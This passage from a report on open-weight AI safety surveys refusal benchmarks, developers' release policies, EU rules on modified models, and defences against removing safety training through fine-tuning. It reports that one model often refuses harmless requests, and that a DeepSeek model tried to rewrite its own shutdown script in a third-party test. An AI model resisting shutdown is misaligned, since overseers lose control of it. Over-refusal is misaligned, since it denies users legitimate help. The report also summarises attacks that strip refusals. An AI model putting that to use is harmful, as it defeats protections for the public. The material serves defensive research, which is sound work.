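| GLM-5.2 | 98.5% | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Inkling | 98.6% | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 98.5% | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 98.7% | 96.0% | 55.1% |

On StrongREJECT, all nine models scored between 98.0% and 99.8%. Scores on the adversarial prompts varied far more, from 36.0% to 96.0%. Claude Fable 5 had the best adversarial score but by far the worst score on benign prompts, which suggests that it often refuses harmless requests. The closed models' scores may partly reflect filters outside the model. None of these figures measures how much safety would remain after fine-tuning.

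Inkling is also a recent large release that used distillation. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's final training phase used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5. Inkling still scored 24 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on the adversarial prompts. A student can therefore be safer than one of its teachers, at least when its developer also does safety work, though it is unclear from the scores what the Kimi data contributed.

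### What developers tested before release

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both tested altered versions of their models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of test for Inkling: internal evaluations, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out its worst-case abilities. FAR.AI tested dangerous knowledge and hacking, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI covered general misuse, and Handshake AI covered conversations with vulnerable users. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about gpt-oss.

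| Release | Safety test of the released model | Test after alteration | Smaller or distilled versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Yes | None reported | No safety results for the six students |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Yes | Yes, fine-tuning | Fine-tuning study used the larger model |
| DeepSeek V3.2, December 2025 | None in the system card | None in the system card | – |
| Inkling, July 2026 | Yes | Yes, fine-tuning and suppressed refusals | Separate tests for Inkling-Small |

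Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters, and Inkling has 975 billion. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports separate safety evaluations for the smaller model, including tests with refusals suppressed. Separate tests matter because the smaller model can behave differently. On FORTRESS's adversarial prompts, it scored 71.6%, about 6 points below Inkling.

DeepSeek's record is weaker. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found that V3.2's system card doesn't mention safety testing before release, though it noted that the company might have run tests and kept the results private. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and xAI. Those grades cover each company's overall safety practices, including governance, so they don't measure how well any particular model refuses harmful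 requests.

DeepSeek published a new policy on 3 December 2026. It will approve hosted services and downloadable weights separately, and it will test every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its hosted service, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. In each area, DeepSeek will compare the candidate with other models and place it in one of three tiers:

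- **L1:** the model is weaker than the strongest open model. DeepSeek can release the weights after its standard safety assessment.
- **L2:** the model matches or beats the strongest open model but not the leading closed ones. Release requires further risk analysis, protective measures and approval from an internal ethics committee.
- **L3:** the model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek will release the weights only if it can show a sufficient margin below its limits for unacceptable risk, and the committee must approve.

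Testing without filters is an improvement because filters can change the results a lot. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, in a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

But removing the filters leaves the model's own refusals in place, so the test covers the model as released and not versions that someone later retrains. Neither news account of the policy mentions a fine-tuning test. Thousands of models with weakened refusals are already available to download, so the assumption that most attackers don't know how to fine-tune a model is a weak reason to skip such a test.

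The tiers also have the same baseline problem as OpenAI's reasoning. Once another company has released a more dangerous model, a DeepSeek model that would have been L2 the month before could become L1 without any change to its weights. The policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full analysis for the top tier. DeepSeek has promised that future model cards will state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish.

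### Responsibility for a modified model in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is normally the company that developed it and put it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies the model becomes a provider too. This happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, the European Commission (2025) asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original:

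$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

Few fine-tuning projects come close to the threshold. Qwen3 models were pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train one on roughly 12 trillion more to reach it. Five passes over 1,000 reasoning examples of 10,000 tokens each come to 50 million tokens, about 240,000 times fewer. Yet similar amounts of training have been enough to undo most of a chat model's refusals.

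If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for other general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has systemic risk.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document the changes and the new training data, but not the whole model. If the original had systemic risk, the law presumes the modified version does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties, including evaluating the model and reducing its risks.

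Below the threshold, the original developer remains the only provider. If the model has systemic risk, that developer must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, even if the model has an open-source licence. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that providers should foresee how smaller ones, including refusal removal, will change it, although the guidelines don't say so directly.

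Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls the result a regulatory blind spot, because removing safeguards takes so little computing. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so someone who publishes a version without refusals probably won't be one. There is some room for a stricter reading, because the general test includes a significant change in systemic risk, the one-third rule is only "indicative", and the FAQ also states that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that each case needs its own assessment. Other laws may still apply, and Gomes points to the EU's revised product liability rules, which can make a company that deploys a modified model liable for harm.

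### The case for open release

One argument for releasing weights is that withholding them doesn't stop people from compromising a model's safety training through fine-tuning, as FAR.AI showed with three closed models. Gomes cites an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, compromised its safety training.

But a company that hosts fine-tuning can check the training and refuse to run the resulting model. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) presents an AI agent that audits fine-tuning for signs of an attack, and considers how attackers might distract it. Nobody can audit training on a stranger's computer. The comparison therefore gives good reason not to treat closed models as safe, but weaker reason to treat open and closed releases as equally risky.

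Gomes also argues that restriction could push people towards less visible alternatives, such as foreign services or unapproved tools. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer specialised AI chips. For many of the others, downloading a model is the most realistic way to have one they control. But the evidence that restriction pushes people to alternatives comes largely from chip smuggling and employees using banned chatbots, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers stopped releasing their most capable models.

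Open models also help defenders, who can run them on private systems and search their own code for flaws. Whether that outweighs the help to attackers depends on how quickly defenders can act. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before open models reach the cyber abilities of today's best closed ones. Thinking Machines, which favours open release, accepts that publishing every model's weights without regard to risk would be unsafe. It proposes widening access in stages, for example through monitored services and hosted fine-tuning, and publishing the weights when the evidence supports it.

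The benefit to safety research is easier to demonstrate. Yong and Bach needed access to a model's activations to show how excuses change its internal state. Latif and colleagues needed Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints, which its developer had published, to trace refusals through each stage of training. Neither experiment would have been possible with a hosted chatbot. However, most of this work used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it is stronger evidence for releasing small and medium-sized models, along with their pretrained bases and checkpoints, than for releasing models with trillions of parameters.

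## Safeguards designed to withstand later training

A developer can't recall published weights, but it may be able to make their safeguards harder to remove. Researchers have tried two main approaches. Tamper-resistant training, which can in principle protect refusals, simulates later fine-tuning during training and changes the weights until the simulated attack fails. Pretraining filtering limits what a model can do once its refusals are gone. It removes dangerous material from the text the model first learns from, which should leave an attacker nothing to recover.

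### Simulating the attack during training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a well-known version of tamper-resistant training called TAR. Its objective nests one training process inside another:

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

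Here θ is the weights the developer will publish, *a* is a fine-tuning attack from a set 𝒜 of simulated attacks, and *a*(θ) is the weights after that attack. *L*<sub>TR</sub> is low if the attacked model is still safe, *L*<sub>retain</sub> is low if the model before the attack still works well, and the two λ values weight these terms. The inner process simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model towards the dangerous behaviour. The outer process then adjusts the original weights to make such attacks less effective.

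TAR treats a fine-tuning attack as a fixed shift in the model's weights, θ. It calculates which change would make the attacked model safer and applies that change to θ. This avoids tracing the effect of a change in θ through every fine-tuning step, which an exact calculation would require.

The choice of *L*<sub>TR</sub> matters a lot. With one version, the model learned to resist only the first few steps of the simulated attack, and the attacker then recovered. Another version, which rewarded the attacked model for being as uncertain as possible about the next token, eventually blocked the whole attack.

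Tamirisa and colleagues mainly used TAR to suppress knowledge. They tested it on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of expert knowledge that is related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons but isn't itself hazardous. The table shows the percentage of questions an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model answered correctly. RMU and LLMU are earlier methods for making a model forget a subject. The last column gives the retained fraction for the biosecurity scores, using the undefended model in place of the pretrained base.

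| Defence | Biosecurity, before attacks | Biosecurity, average after 26 attacks | General knowledge, before attacks | Retained fraction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 | – |
| RMU | 31.2 | 64.9 | 65.8 | 0.14 |
| LLMU | 29.9 | 61.3 | 65.5 | 0.23 |
| TAR | 28.1 | 35.2 | 54.7 | 0.83 |

Random guessing would score 25%. TAR kept most of its effect under these attacks, while the earlier methods lost most of theirs. However, TAR also lowered the model's general-knowledge score by almost 13 points.

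The version of TAR meant to preserve refusals did much worse, giving them little protection even in its developers' own tests. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the model trained with it, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary chat model. Before any attack, it scored 6.3 out of 10 for conversation, while the ordinary model scored 8.1.

### Why defences are hard to test

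Someone who downloads a model can study its finished defence before choosing the data, budget and method for an attack, while the developer has to guess all three before release. A defence that withstands 26 attacks may therefore still fail against a new one.

A safeguard may fail even against the kinds of attack it was originally tested on. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the original tests could make both defences much less effective. In some cases, repeating nearly the same attack with different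 random seeds was enough.

Casper and colleagues see the same gap across the field. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, but when other researchers test these defences, the best last only several hundred steps.

Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, using safe ratings as a comparison. A safe with a TL-15 rating has to withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know that the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A paper that calls a model "tamper-resistant" without stating such limits can lead readers to assume the model withstands much more than was tested.

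The measurements can also be misleading. Qi and colleagues found that WMDP scores sometimes did not correlate with whether a model had actually lost the knowledge being tested. *TamperTest*, a newer testing framework, tracks a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning, not just before and after it, and combines the results into a single score.

### A 2026 test without fine-tuning

TAR's designers assumed that attackers would fine-tune the model. In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested it against two cheap attacks that involve no fine-tuning. They also tested SEAM, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. SEAM's training lowers the cosine similarity between two gradients:

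$$\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{harmful}},\;\nabla_\theta L_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

One gradient gives the weight changes that improve the model's harmful answers, and the other gives those that improve its harmless ones. If the two point in opposite directions, each step towards better harmful answers makes the harmless ones worse, so an attacker should end up with a broken model.

The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model gave harmful responses to prompts from a benchmark called BeaverTails. A separate language model judged the responses. In the middle results column, a defence failed on a prompt if any of 96 variants of the stronger attack produced a harmful response. The last column shows results for a single variant that the researchers picked in advance.

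| Defence | No attack | Any of 96 variants | One variant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 13% | 85% | – |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 58% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 6% |

TAR gave far more protection than SEAM, which gave little. TAR also did best when Kuo and colleagues compared five defences, including RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster, against a fine-tuning attack. The attack succeeded 76.6% of the time against the undefended model and 50.4% of the time against the model defended with TAR.

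TAR's lead is less certain than it appears from these numbers. For the stronger attack on HarmBench, Kuo and colleagues report a success rate of 33% against TAR in one table and 77% in another, though both appear to describe the same test. The TAR model was also much less capable, scoring 47.4% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model and 63.0% for SEAM. Some of its apparent safety may come from weaker answers that the judge didn't rate as harmful.

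Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence, ART, which simulates the stronger attack during training. On a small Gemma model, it cut that attack's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model began refusing 11% of harmless requests. On the Llama model, ART alone did nothing to stop fine-tuning. Adding it to TAR lowered fine-tuning's success rate to 43%, but the stronger attack still succeeded 67% of the time. ART and TAR each seem to help most against the kind of attack their designers simulated, which is a serious weakness when the attacker can choose another. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because users may not need to change the weights.

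### Leaving nothing to recover

These attacks work because the harmful knowledge is still in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning it at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, removing text related to biological threats from the training data for some and leaving the data unfiltered for one.

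The simplest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more selective version, used only on the final portion of the training data, sent the flagged documents to a small classifier that could let harmless ones through. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP's biology questions, but a model could score 46% on these by always picking the longest of the four answers. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and their general abilities showed no clear decline.

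The filtered models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best defences that developers add after pretraining. One such defence, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models gained none of the missing knowledge from the same kind of training. This benefits anyone who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose without testing its safety.

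Teaching models false information about biological threats didn't improve on filtering. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write incorrect versions of scientific documents and mixed them into the training data. This often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because even incorrect biology helped them guess the answers.

The study has several limits:

- The models were small, handled only text and had no chat training. They were also weaker than other open models of their size.
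- Multiple-choice questions test factual knowledge, and causing harm takes much more than that.
- The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood supplied documents together with fine-tuning.

Researchers disagree about how much supplied documents matter. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could simply read it, so the model may add little. But Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for specialist information better than novices do, and the same may be true of models, in which case a model without specialist knowledge would also be worse at finding and using the documents. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

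Filtering is also a poor way to protect refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They argue that a filter can remove scientific knowledge, which consists of precise facts from a small share of documents, but that a willingness to help with harmful requests needs no particular facts and can be learned with very little training.

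Filtering doesn't always work, even for knowledge. OpenAI's filtering had no substantial effect on gpt-oss's biology results. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter a lot, but developers rarely publish enough about their filters for anyone to compare them.

### What a higher cost is worth

With enough data and training, an attacker can undo any of these safeguards, so their value depends on how much harder they make the attack. The computing cost is still low. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 fine-tuning steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200.

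The barrier also shrinks as computing gets cheaper. If the effective cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, a safeguard that should stay out of reach of a budget *B* for *T* years must today cost at least

$$C = B\,r^{T}.$$

The essay sets *r* at 1.4 if only hardware improves, and at 4.2 if training methods also keep improving at their recent rate. To keep the cost of breaking a safeguard above $10,000 for three years, that cost would have to be about $27,000 today in the first case and $741,000 in the second. Even the lower figure is 137 times the $200 estimate.

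Larger models might be harder to tamper with because each training step costs more, but they also learn from fewer examples, so an attacker may need fewer steps. The essay reports finding no published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with model size. From $200 for a 7-billion-parameter model, the cost of tampering would have to grow slightly faster than model size to reach even the $27,000 target at 700 billion parameters.

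O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be a bigger obstacle for attackers than computing. Creating the WMDP questions and training texts cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. They therefore think collecting good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. Their argument is plausible for specialist biology, though nobody has measured how good the data has to be. It doesn't apply to refusals, which even harmless training data can weaken.

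A safeguard that is expensive to remove also protects a model only until someone removes it and publishes the altered weights. Removal therefore has to be too expensive for the most capable person willing to share the result, not just for a typical criminal.

None of these studies measures whether the extra effort needed to remove a safeguard has deterred a real attacker. The evidence that safeguards can prevent accidental removal is stronger, and includes the Wikipedia experiment and Booster's success against the weak attack in TamperBench. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service isn't trying to remove its safeguards, so even a modest one could survive the training.

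### Distillation and protected weights

Tamper-resistant training methods such as TAR and SEAM protect a model by shaping how its weights respond to further training. A student trained on that model's answers starts from different weights. If someone distils mathematics solutions from a TAR-protected teacher into an ordinary pretrained base, the student should therefore be as easy to fine-tune as any other.

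Filtering a teacher's pretraining data has a different effect, because the teacher can't pass on facts it never learned. But the student keeps whatever it learned in its own pretraining. DeepSeek's R1 students, for example, started from Qwen and Llama weights, so filtering R1's pretraining data would have removed nothing from those weights. Filtering the data used to pretrain Qwen or Llama would have left the students with less knowledge to recover, although R1's outputs might have restored some of what was removed.

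Distillation can also help defenders. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Lee et al. (2025), a different team from the one behind ThinkSafe, suppressed a capability by distilling a model into a fresh student using filtered data. The suppression held up well under fine-tuning, but the students had at most 500 million parameters and the attacks lasted no more than 500 steps.

Most of this is inferred from how the methods work. Casper and colleagues list distillation among the changes that researchers have not yet tested adversarially alongside tamper-resistant training. One simple test would be to train two identical students on solutions to the same mathematics problems, one using a protected teacher's solutions and the other an unprotected teacher's, and then compare how quickly fine-tuning removes each student's refusals. Another would be to use the protected model as the student. The student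 would then start with the protected weights, so distillation would be ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

### Advice to developers

Casper and colleagues' paper, updated in August 2026, sets out 16 open problems in five areas: training data, tamper-resistant training, tests of altered models, staged release, and ways to trace where a model came from. They also checked what developers had reported about ten widely downloaded model families as of October 2025. Developers mentioned some safety-related data curation for six of the families. They reported tests of altered versions only for gpt-oss, and did not report tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing for any of the ten. Developers may have done more than they reported. Thinking Machines has since tested altered versions of Inkling.

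In November, the safety organisation Concordia AI and the GLM developer Z.ai published more specific advice in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework recommends filtering hazardous material before training, since a user can't reactivate a capability the model never learned. Before release, developers should test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make through fine-tuning, distillation, model merging or other changes. They should repeat the affected tests whenever the training data, methods or tools change significantly.

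The framework then sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for versions without safeguards. The developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as giving vetted researchers access first or offering the model through a hosted service while the evaluation continues.
- **Red:** the model crosses a limit for unacceptable harm. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

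The green zone sets a stricter test than DeepSeek's December policy appears to, because it explicitly covers altered versions of a model. It also doesn't depend on refusals lasting, which fits the evidence on tamper resistance. Casper co-led the filtering study and gave feedback on the framework, so the two papers aren't fully independent, and their shared support for filtering counts for less than two separate endorsements would.

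Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access, and published the weights last. Staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't make safeguards more durable, and GLM-5.3's were still easy to bypass. Once the weights are public, Tse and colleagues' framework relies largely on hosting sites for oversight, though they acknowledge that restrictions on a model's use don't reliably carry over when someone uploads a modified copy.
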